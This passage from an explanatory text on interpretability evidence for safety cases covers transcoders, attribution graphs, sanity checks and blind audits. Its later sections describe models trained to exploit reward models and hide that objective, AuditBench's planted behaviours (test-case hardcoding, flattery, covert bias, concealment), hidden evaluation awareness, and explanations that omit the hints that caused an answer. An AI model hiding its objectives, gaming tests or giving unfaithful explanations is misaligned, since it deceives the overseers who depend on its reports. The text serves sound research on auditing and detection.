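A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in a network. To explain a mechanism, researchers also need to know how the network gets from one point to the next. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few active features, so it can replace the layer in the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and readability in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

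Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a larger version at Anthropic, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of every MLP layer from there on:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations in layer $\ell'$. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token, and an error of 21.7%.

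The researchers then replaced every MLP in the research model with the transcoder's predictions and kept the original attention layers. This replacement model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of tests. The tests included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure.

A replacement model's errors compound from layer to layer, so researchers build a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. This model uses the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, and it adds the difference between each original MLP output and its reconstruction, $y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}$, back in as a constant. These corrections guarantee that its output on the prompt matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

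An attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote their initials. The full graphs are too large to read, so the researchers typically prune about 90% of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

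Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that reaches one can't go back any further. To measure how much this matters, Ameisen and colleagues make all edge strengths positive and rescale them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of strengths and $I$ is the identity matrix, then

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

gives the total influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more.

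Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from the prompt and 30% from an error node. The replacement score is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$. The completeness score averages the two non-error fractions, with weight 1 for the output and 0.8 for the feature, which gives $(1\times0.8+0.8\times0.7)/1.8=0.76$. It is higher because it partly counts paths that start at an error node, while the replacement score counts only paths that start at the prompt.

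For one prompt, the research model's graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Path length could account for much of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. If errors supply 20% of the input at each step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. The higher replacement score is therefore an improvement only if the shorter paths are faithful to the model.

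### Whether the missing part matters for safety

Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling of a request for malware that searches for passwords, and the model refused it. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. But attackers deliberately choose unusual prompts, so an explanation may be least complete on the inputs that matter most to a safety case.

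Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem. Earlier work had found that reconstruction error falls as autoencoders grow but seems to level off above zero. To find out what remains, Engels and colleagues tried to predict each error, $x-\hat{x}$, from the activations $x$ with a linear map $b^*$. They used about 247,000 activations from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and tested the map on those they had kept out of its training. The part that neither the autoencoder nor the linear map could explain is

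$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x}+b^*x\big)$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that the sum accounts for.

The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. Some of this predictable part probably consists of features that a larger autoencoder would learn. The non-linear part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. New autoencoders reconstructed it less well than the predictable part, and the features they found in it were harder to interpret. It also damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it wasn't mere noise. Engels and colleagues expect it to persist in larger autoencoders, although this is an extrapolation.

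Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Testers could use a small autoencoder to find inputs on which a large one will probably fail too, which takes less compute than training the large one first.

Training autoencoders on a narrower subject helps in part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the same 9-billion-parameter model. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller error, but a larger share of that error was non-linear. If a hospital used a clinical autoencoder, less of the model's activity would be unexplained, but the rest would be harder to turn into features.

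No single one of these figures measures how much of a model is unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers have used "dark matter" for several quantities that are not interchangeable. An activation error of 21.7% does not mean that the features explain 78.3% of the model's behaviour, and it can't be converted into a replacement score.

The scores also don't measure some gaps. A graph can have few error nodes and still leave out the step people wanted to understand, because attribution graphs treat attention patterns as given and don't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended and offered three years as options. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to a feature that responds to the text after that letter, but the graph did not show how the model had identified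 1945 as correct.

Inactive features are missing too, unless researchers add them by hand. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why it invents an answer, researchers need to know why those features stayed inactive. The same difficulty would arise in a safety case about a safeguard that failed to activate.

An incomplete graph can still be useful for some purposes. An error detector, for example, needs only a reliable association between the graph's structure and errors, while an explanation of the model's mechanism has to be correct. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trained a classifier to detect errors in a model's written reasoning from the structure of attribution graphs, and found that structure highly predictive. The patterns differed considerably between kinds of task, so a developer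 would need to validate such a detector for each one.

### The right outputs by a different route

Even a replacement with no reconstruction error on its training data could be wrong about the mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this happens with a network that computes absolute values. For each input number $x_i$, the network's output is

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

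where $\mathrm{ReLU}$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network handles each input separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs found almost exactly these features.

Olah then made one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature of the form

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p^{\top}x-b)$$

which responds to $p$ and outputs $p$. The original network has no special treatment of $p$. The transcoder gains from memorising it because the correct solution needs three active features for this input, while the memorised one needs only one, and training rewards sparsity.

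The transcoder matches the original network on $p$, but not on a slightly different input. Let $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, and suppose no other feature is active. For $p$, $p^{\top}x=3$, so the feature outputs 1 in each of the first three places. Now lower the first input to 0.7. The original network outputs $(0.7,1,1)$, but the transcoder outputs $(0.7,0.7,0.7)$. Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original network's second and third outputs depend on the first input.

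Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence. He also argues that transcoders can't diverge without limit, because each must predict the model's real activations after a single step. As a possible remedy, he adds a training penalty for any difference in how the outputs of the original and the transcoder respond to small input changes. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted.

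Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge from the model's computation than per-layer transcoders, because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model of true-or-false variables, whose real computation is known, to show that the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step contributions that gave the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar risk in their own work. When a model completed the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain. If the chain exists in the model, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful.

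Researchers test a replacement model's graphs by changing features inside the original model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, some features track the last digits and others track the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

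Tests like this are weaker evidence for direct connections than they seem, because an edge already represents how one feature feeds into the next with attention held fixed. Suppressing the first feature is therefore nearly certain to affect the second. Effects further along the path are more informative. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both ranked the influences in the same order.

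The researchers also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but seemed slightly less faithful in this test, so a developer can't assume that reducing reconstruction error gives a more accurate account of the model's mechanism.

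### Familiar and unfamiliar data

A wrong mechanism does the most harm when the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on sequences of brackets, where each closing bracket has to match the type of its opening bracket. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The models' accuracy at closing brackets was perfect on familiar patterns, almost perfect on new ones, and about 75% on deeper nesting.

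The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the few directions that account for most of their variation. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it did much worse on new patterns, where the original still succeeded. An engineer who relied on the simplified model would underestimate what the original can do, which is dangerous if the underestimated ability is harmful.

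Another simplification, which made the layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone who used it to predict the original's reliability at those depths would overestimate it.

The same pattern appeared in models that complete computer code. After training on Java, simplified and original models agreed less on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java. The gaps were largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in a language the model was not trained on.

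A likely reason is that these methods keep whatever varies most, which may not be what matters most. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a network had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When simplified to two directions, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one until at least four directions were kept. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might narrow the gap. They studied small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. A safety case should report agreement on inputs that differ from those used to build the replacement, and whether the replacement looks safer or less safe than the original when they disagree.

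### Deploying a readable model instead

Developers can avoid the gap between a model and its readable replacement by deploying the replacement itself. Rudin (2019) argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She reasons that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes, especially for tabular data with meaningful columns, the common belief that readable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

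Rudin's claim holds in some cases and not in others. The retinal system's two-step design did not reduce its accuracy, but the ventilator network clearly outperformed logistic regression. That result doesn't show that every readable model would do worse than the network, but the hospital would need to find a better one than logistic regression before giving up the network.

A short list of rules isn't enough to produce an essay or a program, so researchers are trying to make language models themselves easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections and made the circuits for simple tasks small enough for people to follow. The method made models less capable for their size, and the researchers had trouble extending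 it beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A developer could study a sparse model to learn about a larger one already in use, but the sparse model would then be a replacement model and would need the same evidence of faithfulness.

Concept models are a compromise in which one network predicts variables that people have named, such as "fluid in the lungs", and a second network makes the diagnosis from those variables alone. The diagnosis can still depend on more than the named concepts, because the variables can carry other information. Suppose the first network outputs 0.91 for fluid when the ward's mark is in the corner of the X-ray and 0.90 when it isn't. A doctor would read both as "fluid present", but the second network could use the difference to detect the mark. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated this leakage in 2021 and found that the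 natural remedies did not fully prevent it.

Rounding each value to yes or no would stop the second network from getting extra information this way. A large fall in accuracy after rounding would suggest that the network had been relying on more than the labels. Rounding gives less protection when there are many variables. In the retinal system's tissue map, the pattern of labels across thousands of points could still reveal something that none of the labels describe, such as the make of the scanner. Engineers can look for such information with a probe, then intervene on it to see whether the diagnosis depends on it.

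## Checking the method where the right answer is known

None of the tests so far can check an explanation against the truth, because nobody knows how the network really works. Researchers can avoid this problem by trying a method on cases where they already know the answer. In a negative control, the network has learned nothing worth explaining, so the method should not produce a convincing explanation. In a positive control, the network contains a known mechanism, usually one the researchers planted, and the method should find it.

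The engineers working on the pneumonia model could scramble the network's weights and see whether the heat maps still highlight the lungs. They could also train a second network to rely on the ward's mark and see whether the heat maps highlight the mark. These controls test the method, so they help the hospital only if the method works about as well on the hospital's model as on the controls.

### Heat maps of untrained networks

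*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two negative controls for heat maps. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the heat map at each stage with the original. The second trains a new copy of the network on shuffled labels until it fits more than 95% of the training examples, which it can do only by memorising them. If training on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses leaves the heat maps unchanged, the maps explain nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

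Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes gradients but sets negative ones to zero on their way back through the network, and its maps hardly changed when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with guided backpropagation, also failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights.

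For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but only if they kept the scores' plus and minus signs. Without the signs, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it. Similar maps therefore don't prove that the method ignores the network. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network,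 and both maps differed from the random network's.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a fault in how the test compares maps. A common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch of each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If both variances are 1, identical maps score 1 and unrelated maps score almost 0. Low similarity counts as a pass, so a method that draws random noise passes with nearly the best possible score. Plain gradients are noisy in deep networks, which helps them to pass.

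Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it. When they covered parts of images with blurred patches, guided backpropagation matched the effect on the output better than plain or integrated gradients did. (Hooker and colleagues' retraining test had put all three below a random ranking.)

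The argument about lower layers doesn't apply when every weight is random, and guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same even then. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies, and their experiments show that the method can be sensitive to the network. But a safety case doesn't have to settle whether the method is good in general. If the heat map of a scrambled pneumonia network also highlights the lungs, then highlighted lungs are not evidence of what the trained network has learned, whatever the reason. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because random noise also passes.

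### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran similar controls on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the description to predict which words in a text activated the feature.

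In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a third version, which gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models.

The descriptions of the random networks' features were not necessarily false. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "trainers". An untrained network still starts from the same numbers whenever it receives the same word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. The description may be faithful, but it reveals nothing that the network has learned. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different words:

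$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word $t$ in the texts that activate the feature most. $H$ is 0 for a feature that responds to only one word and 3 for a feature that responds equally to eight. In trained networks, $H$ rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. It tended to stay lower in random networks.

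Some measures pass this control. *SAEBench* compared trained and random versions of a billion-parameter Pythia model. Autoencoders on the trained version did much better on most measures that use labelled concepts, but on one of them the random version scored higher. Probes on the raw activations were 94% accurate for the trained network and 84% accurate for the random one. A developer who reported only that a probe was 84% accurate would therefore have shown nothing about what the network had learned.

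*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. These are its headline figures:

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

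The closest baseline gives each feature a random direction and lets training move it, as long as the cosine similarity to the starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. Up to 36% of the squared length of the new direction can therefore be learned, and the part of the autoencoder that decides when a feature is active trains freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore matters, but the usual scores differ little between fully trained features and features that have stayed close to random directions.

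### Networks built to contain a known mechanism

A negative control can expose a method that finds structure everywhere, but to learn whether a method finds the right structure, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies the correct circuit, so researchers can compare that circuit with the one a search method returns. Miller and colleagues tested search algorithms on one such model.

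Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method may succeed on them only because they are so tidy. Gupta and colleagues reduced this difference in 2024 with InterpBench, a set of networks each trained to carry out a known circuit. During training, interchange interventions tied each step of the circuit to chosen components and kept the other components from affecting the result. The weights are more realistic than compiled ones, but the circuits are still cleaner than many natural ones. For example, these networks have no backup heads like those in GPT-2 small, because training keeps everything outside the circuit inactive.

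Researchers can also plant features directly in artificial activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* generated activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 features at a time from a known set of 3,200. It then trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the types explained roughly 70% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one recovering only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9%.

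When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. This is a bad sign for a safety case, because the features of a rare dangerous behaviour may also be rare. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and the paper argues that realistic data would only be harder. That is plausible, but the fourth type's near-perfect result shows that the outcome depends heavily on how well the method fits the data.

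### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data without being a good reason for it, like the ward's mark on the X-rays. Shortcuts make good positive controls because researchers can add them to ordinary data and confirm that the model uses them. Bastings and colleagues did this for text classifiers in 2021. They planted words that determined the label and tested whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. Some of the most popular methods did poorly even on the simplest shortcuts, and the researchers recommend repeating the test for every new combination of task and model.

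In these tests, the researchers know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where the user does not, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to rely on planted signals, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, explanations based on named concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. None worked well when the user did not already know about the signal, and they did worst on signals that are hard to see, such as the blur. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on such a signal when it did not.

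A faithful explanation may still not help, as the blur shows. A heat map can only mark places in an image, and a blurred background occupies the same place as a sharp one, so a user who sees the background highlighted has to guess which of its properties matters. The ward's mark is easier because it has its own location, but an engineer who has never heard of it might take a bright spot in the corner for noise. A high success rate with known shortcuts is therefore evidence that a method can confirm a suspicion. The hospital needs a different test to support a claim that the method would have revealed shortcuts nobody suspected.

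### A blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

That different test has to be blind. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes one that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model went on to do whatever it had learned that reward models prefer, including things it had never been rewarded for in training. They then trained it to hide this objective.

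Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, attacks designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

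The result shows that people can uncover a concealed objective without being told what to look for. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data might have been enough. Only one team had neither, and it failed. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, with models that deliberately did badly on tests, access to the outputs alone was also insufficient.

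### AuditBench

Human teams can't repeat a blind audit once they have learned the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One version gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

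The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrate it or on fictional documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of good concealment alone or with those examples and a penalty for confessing. The combinations of behaviour and training method produced 56 models.

The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent ran 16 times on every model with each tool.

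| What the agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model's own guesses at the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Openings forced on the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
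| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internal components. Five tools used this access and averaged a 46.9% success rate on the models easiest to audit, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stricter training against confession, these five did about 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

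Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. For one of the models that are sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With each of two tools that have a helper model, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

A low success rate can result from how the agent uses a tool's output. One model cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and expect it may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, so the figures are a poor guide to what a stronger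 agent or a human expert could do with the same tools.

### What a detection rate supports

Suppose a developer audits a new model with a method that found 58% of planted behaviours, and the method finds nothing. The probability that the model still has a hidden behaviour is

$$P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

where $p$ is the probability before the audit, $d$ is the detection rate, and $f$ is the false alarm rate, the probability that the method reports something in a model with no hidden behaviour. If $p$ and $f$ are both 10%, the audit changes the probability as follows:

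| Detection rate | Probability after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 87% | 1.6% |
| 58% | 4.9% |
| 22% | 8.8% |

In AuditBench, the best tool found 87% of behaviours in the models trained on documents with the milder concealment, and averaged 58% over all the models. For the models trained on conversations with the stricter concealment, the average over all tools was 22%, so a clean audit at that rate is very weak evidence that a model has no such behaviour.

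AuditBench can't be used to estimate $f$, because its agent must make ten guesses and so can never report that a model is clean. The nine or ten wrong guesses also aren't penalised. To estimate $f$, a developer would need to decide in advance what counts as an alarm, then run the whole audit on models with no planted behaviour, as a negative control, and measure how often it raises one.

Repeating the audit helps less than the average detection rate suggests, because some behaviours are much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to mistaken users in 17 of 64. If 16 runs were independent, a method with a detection rate of 22% would succeed at least once in 98% of cases. But repetition doesn't help with a kind of behaviour that the method never finds. For the same reason, the 896 runs behind each tool's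 overall success rate are evidence about only 14 behaviours.

A detection rate therefore supports only the claim that this investigator, using this method, finds a stated share of behaviours like these when they are planted in this way. Extending that claim to the developer's own model requires a separate argument.

### From planted to natural mechanisms

That argument is difficult to make because the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. Asking a model to continue raw text worked best on the models trained on documents, which are also raw text, so its high success rate partly reflects this match between the tool and the training. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in the activations that simple methods can read. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than a model whose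 bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal theirs, while a natural fault such as flattery may appear in the first few conversations. Nobody has shown that planted behaviours are easier to find in general, so success rates on them can't simply be reduced by a standard amount for use in a safety case.

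Tests with planted behaviours are still useful if developers treat failures and successes differently. If a method misses a shortcut planted by the simplest means, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtle one, which is a good reason to leave it out of the safety case. A success is stronger evidence if it holds across several ways of planting the behaviour, and the safety case should report the lowest success rate as well as the average. Developers could also take faults they discovered in earlier models by other means, and test whether an investigator who doesn't know about them can find them with the method. These faults have the advantage that nobody planted them, but there are few of them, and they exclude any that remain undiscovered.

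### Labels for deception

Planting a behaviour provides a label for a whole model, but developers of a detector that monitors a model in use need a label for each answer to count the detector's hits and misses. Such labels are hard to get for deception, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. To call it deceptive, researchers need to know that the model had the correct information and gave a false answer in order to mislead, and they can't determine either from the text of the answer. Instructing a model to lie gives clear labels, but a detector trained on those answers may only learn to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie.

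*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a different internal state: how to tell when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. A model's own statements are a poor guide. The UK AI Security Institute found that, when asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking afterwards doesn't show what the model recognised at the time, and neither does the source of the prompt, since a model can mistake a test question for an ordinary request.

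Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises a test, and to mention neither the test nor the sign in its reasoning. The sign gave them a known label to check interpretability methods against. They tried to predict it from activations recorded before it appeared, using probes and two other kinds of method, but none did so reliably.

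This counts against the methods only to the extent that the sign is a good label for the model's awareness of being tested. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a general knowledge test, but in only 5.0% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the researchers told the model it was being tested, so the sign does reflect what the model has been told on that benchmark. But on AgentHarm, which tests whether models carry out harmful tasks with software tools, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of cases even when the model had been told. On tasks like these, the model may be aware of the test without showing the sign, and a detector that correctly detected this awareness would be marked wrong.

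Donnelly and colleagues could find this weakness because one sentence in the prompt is enough to tell a model that it is being tested. A planted label for deception would be harder to check, because telling the model to deceive would again produce instructed deception.

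## Explanations given in words

Donnelly and colleagues trained their model to write a section sign because its own statements were a poor guide to whether it had recognised a test. Most people who use a language model have only such statements to rely on. They are easy to produce, anyone can read them, and users can ask follow-up questions. Explanations in words can come from the model itself, before or after it answers, or from another model that researchers have trained to describe the first model's activations.

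| Source | What it takes in | How developers train it | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | the prompt | mostly by rewarding good final answers | reasoning written before the answer |
| Explanation after the fact | the prompt, the answer and a question such as "Why?" | rarely for accuracy about itself | reasons for an answer already given |
| Activation oracle | another model's activations and a question | on questions with known answers | an answer to the question |
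| Natural-language autoencoder | one position's activations in another model | to write descriptions from which a partner model can rebuild them | a free-form description |

Unlike an explanation written after the answer, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because the model takes its own reasoning as input while it continues to write. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that the model produces an after-the-fact explanation in a separate computation that starts from the finished answer, so the explanation may be just a plausible story constructed to fit that answer.

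An activation oracle is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra trained weights. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training. Researchers record the model's activations on a text and add them to the oracle's own activations at reserved places in its prompt. The oracle learns to answer questions about the prompt that produced the activations, to make yes-or-no classifications, and to predict the words just before or after the stretch of text the activations came from.

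### Hints that change the answer

A hint experiment tests whether a model's written explanation mentions a known cause of its answer. Researchers ask the model a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes that answer much more common, it is a cause, and a complete explanation should mention it. For a model that assesses patients' notes, the hint could be a line saying that a senior consultant suspects pneumonia.

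Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 to show that a chain of thought can systematically leave out a hint that determined the answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues extended the work to reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of thought before answering. When these models used a hint, their chain of thought included it in only a minority of cases.

Eftekharizadeh ran a version for explanations after the fact. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was X, where X was always wrong. The effect of the hint is

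$$\text{flip rate}=P(\text{answer}=X\mid\text{hint})-P(\text{answer}=X\mid\text{no hint})$$

The second term matters because the models chose X about 22% of the time without any hint.

| Model | Flip rate | Explanations that mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Even the highest of these rates overstates how often a model mentioned a hint it had followed. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 16.7% of explanations when it had resisted it, but in only 3.1% when it had followed it. However, these are small models, and Eftekharizadeh cut off every explanation after 48 tokens, so some might have mentioned the hint later.

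A high mention rate isn't enough either, because a model whose explanations always named the hint would score perfectly. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, therefore included cases where the model agreed with the hint but would have given the same answer without it. They tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from 2026, on exam questions and on personal disputes in which the user first says who is in the wrong. There were 150 cases of each kind. The table shows how often an explanation attributed the answer to the hint.

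| Source of the explanation | Disputes, hint mattered | Disputes, hint didn't matter | Exam, hint mattered | Exam, hint didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
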